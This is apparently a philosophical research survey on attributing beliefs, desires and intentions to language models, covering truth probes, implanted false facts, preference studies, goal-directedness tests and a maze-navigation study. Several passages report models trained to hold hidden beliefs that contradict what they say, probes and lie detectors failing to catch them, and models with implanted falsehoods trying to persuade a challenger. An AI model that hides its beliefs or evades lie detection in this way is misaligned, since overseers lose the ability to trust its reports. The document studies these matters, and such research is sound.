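Later work extended the result to other networks and rules. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on the game, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and without labelled examples recovered the board layout with up to 99% accuracy. In *MetaOthello* (2026), researchers trained networks on more than one version of Othello at once and found that they could also use a probe for the classic game to alter boards in a variant.

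The Othello board clearly meets the accuracy and use conditions. It barely tests the other two, because no square on a board is marked "not black" or "black or white", and two versions of Othello are hardly different subjects.

### Looking for a mark of truth

A chatbot can discuss any subject, so researchers can't probe for every fact as they did for every square. They have looked instead for a general mark that separates true statements from false ones. The usual method is a linear probe:

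probability that the statement is true = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

The x's are the activations at the end of the statement, minus their average, and the w's are weights that the probe learns from labelled examples. If we think of the activations as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, the weights define a direction in that space, which researchers call a truth direction. The further the activations lie along it, the truer the statement is according to the probe.

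In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained early probes that did well on statements such as "Paris is the capital of France", but none of their statements contained negations. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tried the method on sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", and on one set of common facts the accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. Giving the probes some training on other negated sentences did not solve the problem. Whatever the probes had detected was accurate on the original sentences but not coherent across negation.

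In *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found that larger models represent the truth of simple statements along a direction in their activations. Altering the activations along this direction changed whether a model called a statement true or false. But the directions for affirmative and negated sentences about cities seemed to differ.

In *Truth is Universal* (2024), Lennart Bürger, Fred Hamprecht and Boaz Nadler proposed an explanation for why negation can mislead a probe. They found two directions in the activations of models including Gemma-7B and LLaMA3-8B. The first, general direction separates true statements from false ones. The second does the same for affirmative sentences but is reversed for negated ones. Suppose, as a simplification, that each sentence scores +1 or −1 on each direction and the probe adds the two scores. True affirmative sentences then score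 +2 and false ones −2, but all negated sentences score 0, so the probe can't tell which of them are true.

| Sentence | General direction | Direction sensitive to negation | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France (true) | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| Paris is in Australia (false) | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Paris is not in Australia (true) | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Paris is not in France (false) | −1 | +1 | 0 |

Both directions give the right answer on the first two rows, so training a probe on those rows alone can't separate them. The probe's answers on the last two rows are then no better than guesses. Bürger and colleagues took both directions into account and classified simple statements with 94% accuracy. The calculation doesn't explain why some training on negated sentences failed to help the early probes, which may have had other faults.

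Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, showed that the two directions are a temporary stage in the network's calculation. They examined all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B. At layer 7, the direction sensitive to negation accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth and the general direction for about 10%. In the early layers, a probe trained on affirmative sentences therefore got negated ones almost exactly backwards. At layer 12, the layer Bürger and colleagues had studied, each direction accounted for about 33%. By the middle layers the general direction dominated, and the same kind of probe handled negation well. The failure on negation therefore seems to depend on the layer. Yuntai Bao and colleagues had also disputed this failure in *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), suggesting that it depends more on the language model than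 on the type of probe.

### How far a truth direction reaches

Coherence on simple sentences now looks achievable, but uniformity is more doubtful. Poulis and colleagues measured uniformity by the probability that a probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. A probe trained on single sums such as "37 + 15 = 52" scored 0.96 on statements about cities. This is a striking success because sums and cities have little in common except that statements about them can be true.

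The probes did much worse when the network had to track intermediate results. One example was "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." A probe trained on lists of two cities scored 0.57 on lists of five. A probe trained on lists of five scored 0.82, so the activations contained information about the answer, but along a different direction. Probes trained on sums with two operations scored below 0.65 on sums with three.

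Some of these failures are not evidence against belief. If a model can't work out a long sum in one pass, it has no true belief about the answer for a probe to find. Poulis and colleagues did not compare their probes with the models' own answers, and they tested only models with 2 to 9 billion parameters.

Probe results also depend on the text around a statement. When researchers put "Is the following correct?" before a simple factual statement, the truth direction became almost unrelated to the one they had found without the question. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025), in *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, found that probes worked well on short conversations that ended with a lie but poorly on longer ones in which the lie came earlier. Adding a fixed phrase at the end of every conversation helped a great deal, which suggests that the model still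 carries the information but a probe has to read it at the right point. von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, report that many probes also fail when a model plays someone with false beliefs.

Interventions on truth directions test use mostly by checking whether the model changes its verdict when asked for one. A belief should also affect other behavior. Someone who believes that a bridge is closed will say so, but will also take another road and leave earlier.

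### Training false facts into a model

One way to look for these wider effects is to give a model a belief and see what it does with it. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, did this with false facts, mostly in the model Llama 3.3 70B. One was that people usually bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. They compared three methods:

1. Telling the model the false fact in its instructions, using the most persuasive of 20 versions.
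2. Editing the weights associated with the fact, as researchers had done to move the Eiffel Tower to Rome.
3. Training the model on 40,000 invented articles, textbook pages and other documents in which the fact was true, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

Slocum and colleagues then gave the model tasks that depended on the false fact but didn't mention it. For the fact about cakes, these included programming a smart oven, describing safety rules for a bakery kitchen, and estimating a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. A second language model judged whether each answer fitted the false fact or the true one, and the researchers left out ambiguous answers. Instructions and invented documents both produced answers that fitted the false fact, except when the fact was absurd. Editing the weights mostly failed. It might change one consequence of a fact without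 changing the others.

Slocum and colleagues tested whether the models would give up the false fact when challenged. They told the models that they had just learned something false and should answer from common sense. They also had another model argue against the fact over four turns. Models that had the fact only from their instructions often gave it up, while models trained on the documents usually kept it, and some of these tried to persuade the other model. In a separate test with Qwen3-32B, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, longer reasoning had almost no effect.

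"It set the oven to 450°F because it believes that cakes bake at that temperature" is a good explanation here. The researchers know about the belief from the training rather than inferring it from the oven program, and attributing the same belief also predicts the maintenance budget. When they changed the belief, the behaviour changed too. But the training altered many weights at once, so it doesn't identify an inner state that caused the oven setting.

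The results from probes are harder to interpret. A standard truth probe generally classified the implanted facts as true and the facts they replaced as false. It did so both for models trained on documents and for models that had only received instructions, even though the instructed models dropped the claim when challenged. The probe therefore did not distinguish a lasting conviction from something the model was merely going along with.

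Slocum and colleagues ran a stricter test on a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, with 20 false and 20 true facts implanted together. They trained probes specifically to tell the implanted falsehoods from true statements, and always tested them on a subject that was not in the probes' training data. The probes caught most of the falsehoods, but missed all those about events too recent to be in the model's original training data and three of the five about slightly earlier events. These were also the most plausible falsehoods, and a model with no special training often preferred the false version of the most recent events. Even when a probe detects a falsehood, the model may not disbelieve it, because the probe may be responding to the style of the invented documents, which used more words for surprise than ordinary web pages do.

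*Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026), a successor study, used 13 models trained to have hidden beliefs that contradicted what they said. Cooney confirmed the beliefs from the models' written reasoning and checked that they carried over to new tasks. The study compared four lie detectors, two of which were probes. When a prompt simply told a model to lie, all four did better on more capable models, across 31 models of up to a trillion parameters. On the models with hidden beliefs, both probes were much less accurate. The detector that read the models' reasoning still scored 0.82 (guessing scores 0.5), partly because Cooney had selected beliefs that showed up in the reasoning. Cooney concluded that current detectors can't support confident claims about what models believe.

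### Truth and common opinion

A probe may be accurate because it has found something that usually accompanies truth, such as being widely believed or easy to look up. Researchers train probes on settled facts, which have both properties. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that coherence doesn't rule out these alternatives. Common opinion can be nearly as consistent as truth. If most people believe that Paris is in France, for example, most also reject the claim that it isn't.

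The evidence is mixed on whether probes track common opinion. Slocum and colleagues found that one of their stricter probes responded partly to how normal a statement seemed. But common opinion doesn't easily explain how a probe trained on sums could sort statements about cities, since few people have an opinion about most sums of two-digit numbers.

The implanted facts don't show whether a probe detects the model's own view or common opinion, because 40,000 documents make a claim common as well as apparently true. A better test would use documents in which nearly everyone believes that cakes bake at 450°F but every careful trial shows that 350°F is right. A probe for common opinion should then favour 450°F, and a probe for the model's own view should favour 350°F. The difference matters because, if the model relies on a record of what people say, attributing beliefs to it will predict its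 answers well except where common opinion is wrong.

### Belief or acceptance

The probe treats instructions and training alike, which is also relevant to Friedman and Duede's objection that a probe might detect acceptance, like that of the builder who plans on late timber, rather than belief. Slocum and colleagues' strangest case looks rather like acceptance. A model trained to believe that gravity weakens with the cube of distance, not the square, used the false law to solve physics problems but could identify it as false when they asked it to criticise a text. Perhaps it accepted the law for the sake of the problems, or perhaps it had different beliefs in different contexts, a possibility Friedman and Duede also mention.

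An experiment to separate belief from acceptance has to vary the stakes and the evidence independently. Suppose researchers train a model on documents that say an invented glue sets in twenty minutes. The model then plans repairs and can allow either twenty minutes or an hour. Let the shorter wait be worth 1 if the glue has set, and let a failed joint cost c. A model that is 90% confident should choose the shorter wait only if

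0.9 × 1 > 0.1 × c,

that is, if c is less than 9. It would therefore allow twenty minutes for a paper model and an hour for a wheelchair ramp without changing its mind about the glue, so its plan is as ambiguous as the travel agent program's choice of train.

The researchers would also need an estimate that doesn't depend on the stakes. They could ask how likely a spare test strip is to have set after twenty minutes, when nothing depends on the strip. They would take a probe reading for "the glue sets in twenty minutes" in each case, and finally alter the state the probe found.

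| Change | If the probe has found a belief | If it has found an acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| A failed joint costs more | The plan may change, but the reading and the estimate stay the same | The reading changes with the plan, but the estimate stays the same |
| A laboratory reports that the glue was still soft after twenty minutes | The reading and the estimate both fall | The estimate falls, but the reading falls only if the plan changes |
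| Researchers push the state towards "false" | The estimate falls, and the plan may change | The plan changes, but the estimate stays the same |

The last row is the most informative because it tests what the state causes as well as what it correlates with. The first row needs a control, since Poulis and colleagues found that even a short added question can change a truth direction. Researchers could keep the same alarming words about the ramp but make the danger depend on its paint instead of its glue. If the reading changes just as much, the words are causing the change, not the danger of being wrong about the glue.

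### Which conditions the evidence supports

Accuracy has the best support, both for the Othello board and for simple facts in language models. Coherence has partial support. Probes can handle negation if researchers choose the right layer, but the model that used a law of gravity and also called it false was incoherent. Uniformity has the weakest support, because a truth direction that works for cities and single sums may fail on a list of five cities, in a long conversation or in a model that hides what it believes.

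There is strong evidence that the Othello model uses its representation of the board, since changing one disc in that representation changes the predicted moves as the rules require. In language models, researchers have shown that truth directions affect verdicts of "true" and "false", and that implanted facts affect a wide range of behaviour, but they have not yet shown that truth directions are responsible for the effects of implanted facts. We can therefore explain the oven setting by a belief about cakes, and expect that explanation to hold in other tasks, but we cannot locate the belief in the model.

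## What desires explain in language models and agents

A belief about baking temperatures can explain the number a model writes in an oven program, but not why it writes the program. If a person had written it, we would add a desire, such as wanting a cake. For a model, the obvious addition is that a user asked for it. It is harder to find out whether the model also wanted to help, or wanted anything, than to find out what it believes. Researchers can train a probe for belief on sentences they know to be true or false, but they have no similar list of things a model is known to want.

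### Arguments for attributing desires

The clearest candidates for having desires are programs that keep a written record of their goals. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) discuss "language agents", which combine a language model with files of memories and plans. In 2023 Park and colleagues built a simulated town of such agents, called Smallville. Each agent starts with a backstory that gives its job, relationships and goals. The program adds the agent's observations to a file of memories in ordinary English. It then uses the language model to rate the memories for importance, draw general conclusions from them and write a plan for the day, which the model can revise if something unexpected happens.

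One agent's backstory gave it the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. It invited the other residents of the town, asked what they would like to do there, and worked their answers into its plans. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest that such an agent desires something if its memory contains a sentence stating that it does.

They argue that this is enough on most theories of desire. According to the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, an agent desires an outcome if it tends to act in ways that would bring that outcome about if its beliefs were true, and the invitations fit that description. An interpretationist can add that the agent's many conversations have little in common except the party, which gives them the kind of unity Bennett asked for. But if desiring something means being disposed to feel pleasure when it seems to have happened, as other theories hold, the agent has no desires unless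 it can feel pleasure.

The party goal also does well on the tests for a BDI explanation. Anyone can read it in the backstory before the first invitation goes out, and a researcher could delete it and see whether the invitations stop. In these respects it resembles the delivery robot's goal of reaching Room 12. But the robot behaved the same when we renamed its goals G0035, because its program did not use the meanings of the names. In Smallville the language model reads the words, so replacing "You desire that" with "G0035" might well change what the agent does. The written goal therefore explains the party, but it does not show whether the language model that reads it wants anything.

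An ordinary chatbot has no file of this kind. Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman take an interpretationist approach to its desires in *What does ChatGPT want?* (2025). Such an account needs a goal that predicts replies on many subjects, including where rival goals would lead to different replies. For example, a chatbot that wants to please its user and one that wants to tell the truth will mostly give the same answers until the user says something false.

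Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever's more direct argument, as Goldstein and Levinstein summarise it, starts from the fact that chatbots can answer questions and make suggestions. In people, these abilities belong to a cluster of features that also includes knowing and wanting things. The argument works only if these features also go together in machines. A satellite navigation system answers questions and suggests routes, but few people conclude that it wants them to reach their destination. Cappelen and Dever could reply that a chatbot has far more of the cluster than a navigation system does. That strengthens their case, but a chatbot might still lack desires.

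Coding agents may provide better evidence of desires than chatbots do. They break a task into parts, write and test code, and try something else when a test fails, sometimes for many steps. Goldstein and Levinstein find it natural to say that such an agent wants to satisfy the user's specification. They also see reasons for doubt. The goal comes from the user's prompt, an agent without lasting memory starts each session from scratch, and several kinds of training and instruction shape what it does, with no clear order of priority.

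The first worry seems the least serious. People often acquire a desire because someone asked them for something, and the desire still explains what they do next. But a rival explanation is that the agent simply follows instructions. To show that a model has desires of its own, researchers would have to find preferences that nobody put in the prompt.

### Choices between outcomes

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for such preferences by asking 23 models to choose between outcomes. They wrote 500 outcomes, from "You receive a kayak" to an asteroid devastating the Earth. They showed each model two at a time and asked which state of the world it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They put the outcomes in both orders and usually asked each question ten times.

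To see whether the answers formed a ranking, they gave every outcome an average utility, μ, and a variance, σ², which allows for inconsistent answers. The probability of choosing x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) ),

where Φ is the area under the standard bell curve up to that point. If x is ahead by 1 and the two variances add up to 1, the model should choose x about 84% of the time.

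The formula fitted larger models better than smaller ones. Larger models also had fewer circular preferences, such as choosing a kayak over a horse, a horse over a parrot, and a parrot over a kayak. Random choices would make a quarter of all sets of three options circular, but in the largest models fewer than 1% were. Mazeika and colleagues also asked open questions, such as which painting from a museum the model would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time.

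Some of this is automatic. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) shows that when a model has to answer with one token, its choices have exactly the form of a standard economic model:

P(A) = e^(z_A) / (e^(z_A) + e^(z_B)).

Here z_A and z_B are the scores that the network computes for the two answers, and an economist could call them utilities. For any single question, a language model therefore has utilities as trivially as a stone does. But it isn't trivial that an outcome keeps roughly the same utility across different questions. There are 124,750 possible pairs of 500 outcomes, and Mazeika and colleagues used only two numbers per outcome to predict the choices. Dennett took this kind of compression as the mark of a real pattern.

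*The Innate Economic Preferences* also tests its method on a model trained to have one of two known levels of risk aversion. The method recovered both levels from choices that were not in the training, which makes it more believable when it finds a preference that nobody intended. But a single ranking may be too simple. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) treats one model's repeated choices as a mixture of several rankings, and finds that this predicts the model's preferences better than a single ranking does.

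### What happens when a model can decline to choose

The most widely discussed result in *Utility Engineering* concerned human lives. Mazeika and colleagues calculated from GPT-4o's choices that it would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, suspected that the result depended on forcing the model to choose. They had GPT-4o compare the same eleven countries in pairs. It favoured some countries over others when all four available answers favoured one side, but when they added a fifth answer, "No preference", it chose that for every pair.

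Khan and colleagues found other effects of format. When they reversed the order of the possible answers to survey questions, or asked for a number instead of words, models' answers often shifted by more than the typical difference between countries in human surveys. Asking models to give reasons before comparing cover letters for a job changed some of their ratings considerably.

In Mazeika and colleagues' own earlier tests of rewording, GPT-4o's utilities stayed much the same when they translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, renamed the options or put the questions in the middle of a long programming task. They also noticed that models sometimes choose "A" whichever outcome it stands for, and argued that this is how a model expresses indifference. GPT-4o chose "A" either way when the options were a car and $3,000. It chose the money when they raised the sum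 to $10,000 and the car when they lowered it to $1,000.

The two sets of results are compatible, because none of those rewordings let a model decline to choose, which was the change that most affected the results for countries. The forced choices may reveal a faint tendency that only breaks ties. The formula can't distinguish such a tendency from a strong desire, because it measures how consistently a model chooses, not how much the outcome matters to it. By this measure, someone who always takes the left of two identical cups would seem to have a strong preference for it.

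An answer of "no preference" isn't decisive either. Companies train chatbots to say that all lives are equally valuable, so the answer may be a learned statement that has no influence on other decisions. *Mind the Gap* (2026) compares the preferences models state with those their choices reveal. It lets models answer "equal" or "depends" to moral dilemmas, leaves these answers out of the rankings, and reports separately how often models give them. This is more informative than forcing a choice, but it still asks models about their preferences. To find out whether a preference explains anything else, researchers need a task that doesn't ask for one.

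### Offering models what they prefer

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, used writing tasks for this purpose. They first ranked outcomes by each of seven models' preferences, using the method from *Utility Engineering*. The outcomes included saving the lives of people from various countries, saving animals such as giant pandas, and adopting particular policies. The rankings predicted 94.4% of held-back choices, so by this measure the preferences were very coherent.

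The models then wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures and translations from Chinese. The prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would bring about an outcome if the model's entry won. One version of the prompt offered an outcome from the top third of that model's ranking, and the other offered one from the bottom third. Three language models judged which of the two entries was better, without seeing what the sponsor had offered. Zhou and Ackerman also tried other changes to the prompt to check that the judges could detect a difference in effort.

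| Change to the prompt | How often the changed version won |
|---|---|
| Offer a preferred outcome instead of a dispreferred one | 51.2% |
| Add an instruction to try hard | 76.8% |
| Call the model "world-class" instead of "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Offer a harmful outcome instead of none | 40.5% |

The first figure is no different from chance. Zhou and Ackerman found no clear effect in any of the 28 combinations of model and task, whereas telling the models to try hard worked in 25. Larger gaps in utility made no difference, nor did letting the models reason before writing an essay. The models did no better work with the prospect of saving 1,000 lives than in a competition with nothing at stake.

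We would expect someone who said they badly wanted to save those lives to try harder. A desire that affects only a model's answers to questions about preferences explains hardly more than a dormitive virtue does. But the models may have had the desire and not believed in the sponsor, which would be the familiar trade-off between belief and desire. Models wrote worse when a win would pay for something harmful, which counts somewhat against this reading. But safety training might make a model hold back whenever harmful words appear, whether or not it expects any consequences. The models may also resemble people who do their job equally well for every client, including those whose causes they dislike.

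Preferences may also guide decisions without affecting effort. Zhou and Ackerman cite a 2026 study by Slama and colleagues, who found that models' preferences matched their donation advice and which requests they refused, but had mixed effects or none on how well they performed tasks. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) used preferences fitted to models' answers to questions to predict what the models would do in the last round of each of several games, when they had no later moves to plan for. The predictions were most consistently wrong about the model's own payoff. The size of the errors about a partner's payoff or the environment varied by game and model.

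The evidence therefore supports only some explanations that appeal to preferences. A model's preference for a cause may explain why it recommended a particular charity, but no evidence so far supports the claim that a model wrote a better essay because it wanted the prize.

### Whether a model does its best

In those experiments the preferences came from the model. Researchers can also give a model a goal and ask how fully it pursues it. A poor result alone doesn't answer the question, since the model may have tried hard and lacked the ability. Tom Everitt and colleagues dealt with this in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* by defining goal-directedness as

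(actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its abilities − random result).

A model that acts at random scores 0, and one that does as well as its abilities allow scores 1, even if it fails. Maximum entropy goal-directedness does not adjust for ability in this way.

In one task, a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. Each block is between 5 and 10 centimetres high, and the model can measure a block as often as it likes, with a typical error of 10% each time. Everitt and colleagues tested the model's measuring ability separately, then simulated the towers it would build if it measured just as carefully during the larger task. In an invented example, a tower of two random blocks averages 15 centimetres, and the model's measuring ability would let it average 17. If its towers actually average 16.5 centimetres, it has gained 1.5 of the possible 2 centimetres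 and scores 0.75.

They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic on this task and three others with blocks. Most did not fully use their abilities. All eight took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only the first step in a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without taking them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full scores.

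The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, and in a similar order when the researchers knocked down a tower and recorded how much of it each model rebuilt, which is some evidence of a lasting trait. The researchers also told Gemini 2.0 Flash either to "really go for it" or that its answer didn't matter. Encouragement improved its towers and discouragement made them worse, but even with encouragement the model fell well short of what its abilities allowed.

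These scores are weak evidence about current agents, since the newest of the eight models dates from early 2025. The method is still useful, provided that a model tries harder at a small task than at a large one. If the model was already careless when it measured a single block, the researchers will underestimate its ability and overestimate its goal-directedness. A low score is also ambiguous because, as Everitt and colleagues point out, training may have taught models to finish quickly or keep their answers short. A model that stops measuring early could be pursuing one of those goals efficiently while putting little effort into the user's.

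### One model in a maze

These studies all either set aside or assume what the model believes. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined a model's apparent beliefs and its goal together in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They placed GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, in a maze. The model received the whole maze as text, with symbols for walls, open squares, its own position and the goal. The prompt told it to reach the goal in as few steps as possible. The model reasoned in writing, chose one move, and then received the updated maze.

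The model tried each of 300 mazes ten times, in sizes from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares. In the smallest mazes, 97.3% of its moves lay on a shortest path to the goal, compared with 78.7% in the largest. It made no mistakes in grids without inner walls, but only 66.6% of its moves were right in the most intricate mazes. Its mistakes became more common as the task got harder, as one would expect of an agent trying to reach the goal with limited ability.

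Arghal and colleagues then changed the mazes without making them harder, by reflecting them, rotating them, swapping their rows with their columns, or exchanging the start and the goal. None of these changes had a statistically significant effect on the model's performance. This counts against some simple explanations that don't involve a goal, such as a habit of moving up and to the right, which would do well in one version of a maze and badly in its mirror image.

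The results with keys were less clear. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door but left the now useless key, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves took it towards the key. In another maze, two equally short paths led to the goal, and a useless key lay on one of them. The model picked up that key in 67.3% of runs, although an agent with no interest in keys should have no reason to favour that path. It reached the goal in 71.4% of runs with the key present and 75.5% without it.

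The agent trained on Keys and Chests also went after keys it couldn't use, but training had rewarded that agent for opening chests with keys. Arghal and colleagues suggest that GPT-OSS-20B learned to associate keys with progress from text about games. A simpler possibility is that the model misapplied part of their prompt for these mazes, which explained at some length that the agent must pick up a key before it can open a door. The model may have followed this instruction where it wasn't needed. The detours would then come from a mistake about how to reach the goal, not from a second desire. Removing the instruction from the prompt, or replacing the key with an unfamiliar object that works in the same way, would help to show which explanation is right.

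### The map inside the model

A wrong move may still make sense given an agent's mistaken beliefs about where things are. To find out whether the model's mistakes were of this kind, Arghal and colleagues trained a probe to reconstruct the maze from the model's activations just before the model began to reason. The probe classified each square as a wall, an open space, the agent or the goal, and was right about 70% of the time. The resulting maps were blurred, with several neighbouring squares marked as the goal, but the probe's best estimate of the agent's or the goal's position was less than two steps off on average, even in the largest mazes.

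Arghal and colleagues then worked out the best moves on each decoded map and compared them with the model's moves. On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were optimal on the decoded map. Of the moves that were mistakes in the real maze, 57.9% were optimal on the decoded map. The researchers conclude that many of the model's failures come from an inaccurate picture of the maze rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

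If that is right, it is just the sort of explanation that BDI models promise, in which one goal and a false belief account for a mistake. But the real maze predicts the model's moves better than the decoded map does, at about 87%. The study's averages allow a rough breakdown of every 1,000 moves:

| The move is optimal on | 7 × 7 mazes | 15 × 15 mazes |
|---|---|---|
| Both the real maze and the decoded map | 888 | 657 |
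| The real maze only | 85 | 130 |
| The decoded map only | 13 | 128 |
| Neither | 14 | 85 |

In the small mazes, when the model's move fitted only the real maze or only the decoded map, it usually fitted the real maze. The most likely explanation is that the probe misread the model, which had more information about the maze than the decoded map showed. In the large mazes, the real maze and the decoded map fitted the model's moves about equally well. An error in a decoded map may therefore come from the probe or from the model, and only the model's own errors can explain its moves.

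The 57.9% should also be compared with the rate expected by chance. If only one of four moves is right, a mistaken agent makes one of the other three. A faulty map that recommends one of those three will match the mistake a third of the time by chance, one that recommends two of them will match it two-thirds of the time, and one that recommends only the correct move will never match it. A good control would be to move the goal on the real map by a random step or two, so that the altered map is about as inaccurate as the decoded one, and count how many mistakes it fits. If it fits nearly as many, the decoded maps provide little evidence of what the model believed.

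Arghal and colleagues also tried to allow for the blurring by considering three, five or ten likely positions for the agent and the goal instead of one. The decoded maps then accounted for more moves than the real maze did. An agent unsure of the goal's position might well behave like this, but extra candidates also make a match easier. If one possible goal lies to the north and another to the east, a move in either direction fits, and with ten candidates almost any move may fit. A fair comparison would have to give the real maze the same leeway, or use the map to assign a probability to each move and penalise predictions that spread probability over many moves.

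### Plans and interventions

In the same study, Arghal and colleagues looked for plans by training a small network, or decoder, to predict the agent's next ten moves, all at once, from three sets of activations. With activations from after the model had reasoned, the decoder predicted the next move correctly 66.5% of the time, compared with 41.5% with activations from before the reasoning and 25% for guessing. Its best accuracy for seven moves in a row was 3.8%. The decoder did better with activations from after the reasoning for sequences of up to four moves, and with those from before it for longer sequences. The researchers suggest that reasoning makes the model's activations represent less about the general layout and more about the next move.

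The decoder's 3.8% success rate at predicting seven moves could come from the shape of the mazes, with no plan that long inside the model. Random guessing would get all seven right only 0.006% of the time, but paths through a maze often continue in a straight line. If each move repeated the last one two-thirds of the time, a decoder that got the first move right in 41.5% of cases and then predicted the same move six more times would get all seven right about 3.6% of the time (0.415 × (2/3)⁶). The result for a single move is more solid, but the move is usually already determined by the time the model finishes reasoning, so finding it in the activations is unsurprising.

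Only an intervention could show that the model uses the map or the plan, and the attempts so far have mostly failed. Arghal and colleagues ran the model on pairs of 7 × 7 mazes with different agent or goal positions and different correct moves. They copied activations from one run into the other and checked whether the model's move changed to match. It changed in none of 456 attempts when they copied a single layer, including at the points where the probe had read the map. It changed every time when they copied all the layers at once.

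The successful intervention is weak evidence of a map, because copying every layer's activations for the text of the maze is nearly the same as giving the model the other maze, and copying every layer just before the answer is nearly the same as giving it the other answer. The failed interventions don't rule out a map, because the information may be spread over several layers, as the researchers suspect. In the Othello network, by contrast, changing one disc on the decoded board changed the predicted moves as the rules required. Nobody has yet done the same with a wall or a goal in the maze model.

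Even a successful edit to the map would not show that the model has a desire, because the probe finds the square marked as the goal, and a model could represent that square without wanting to reach it, just as it represents the walls. To look for the desire, researchers could keep the maze the same and tell the model to stay as far from the marked square as possible. The moves should then reverse while the decoded map stays the same, and whatever else changes in the activations would be a candidate for the desire. Researchers could copy only those changed activations into a run with the original instruction and check whether the model moves away from the marked square.

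## What intention adds to belief and desire

Beliefs and desires often leave a choice open. In one maze that researchers gave GPT-OSS-20B, two equally short paths led to the goal. Knowing the maze and wanting to reach the goal would give an agent no reason to prefer either path, but it still has to take one. People in this position pick one and don't compare the paths again at every step. Michael Bratman argued in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) that someone who has picked has an intention, a further state that does things beliefs and desires don't.

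### What an intention does

Bratman was interested in agents with limited time to think. Cariani, in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, illustrates Bratman's theory with a cook who has to feed a family of four for a weekend and decides to make pasta on Saturday. Once that is decided, the cook can stop comparing dishes. The cook now has to make sure the ingredients are in the house by Saturday, which may lead to a further intention to go to the shop. While planning the meal, the cook can ignore options that are irrelevant to it or would conflict with it. The plan can also leave details open, such as how many grams of cheese to buy. Bridewell describes intentions as stored results of deliberation, and points out that without them a plan made now would have no connection with what the agent does later.

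Intentions are stable, but people can give them up. In another of Cariani's examples, someone has bought train tickets to see a musical in New York when a favourite artist announces a concert in Washington. They may or may not reconsider. Bratman thought that sticking to a plan without reflection is rational if it comes from habits that are reasonable to have. He didn't expect people to deliberate each time about whether to reconsider.

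Desires don't have to fit together as closely as intentions do. A person can want to eat chocolate cake and also want to lose weight, but something has gone wrong if they intend to have lunch with a friend and to be on a plane at the same time. People also intend to do things they don't much want to do. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) gives the example of exercise.

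### The two bombers

Bratman used the example of two wartime pilots to separate what people intend from what they merely foresee. Both pilots want to help their side win. Terror Bomber plans to kill the children in a school, which he thinks will frighten the enemy into surrendering. Strategic Bomber plans to destroy a munitions factory next to a school, and he is certain that the explosion will kill the children. Both pilots expect the children to die and choose to go ahead.

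Their plans make them think and act differently. Terror Bomber has to work out how to kill the children, for example by finding out when they will be in class. If he considers a troop movement that would lead the enemy to evacuate the school, he has to reject it because it would defeat his plan. Strategic Bomber has no such reason to reject it, and he doesn't have to work out how to kill the children. If the children survived, Terror Bomber would try again, but Strategic Bomber would be satisfied as long as the factory was destroyed.

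We can ask the same questions about a machine. Suppose the delivery robot wears down the carpet every time it uses the west corridor, and has a record of this. If someone puts down a protective mat, the robot will drive over it and deliver the parcel as before. It won't look for uncovered carpet, so it doesn't intend to wear the carpet down.

### Whether beliefs and desires could do the same work

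Some philosophers accept that people have intentions but think intentions consist of beliefs and desires. According to Neil Sinhababu, someone intends to do something if they desire it and have a suitable belief about how to bring it about. He argued in 2013 that this account can explain why people stop deliberating once they have formed an intention. Michael Ridge had proposed a more elaborate combination in 1998. On his view, roughly, to intend to go east is to want that more than any alternative and to want not to deliberate about it further.

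The maze doesn't help us choose between these views and Bratman's. After one step, the path the agent picked is the shorter one, so a desire to take the shortest route is enough to keep the agent on it. We need a case in which the agent chooses long before it acts.

Suppose that at nine o'clock an agent picks the east route for a trip at ten, when both routes are equally quick. At half past nine, it learns that the west route will be ten seconds quicker. It hasn't told anyone about its choice or prepared for the trip, so it would lose nothing by changing its mind. If only its beliefs and its desire for a quick trip matter, it should go west. If it has the kind of intention Bratman described, it may well go east, because ten seconds is too small a gain to make it reconsider its choice.

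Ridge could reply that the agent goes east because it doesn't want to think about routes again. In that case, an agent that has just compared the routes to advise someone else should switch, since it has already done the thinking. Bratman's view allows it to stay with its plan even then.

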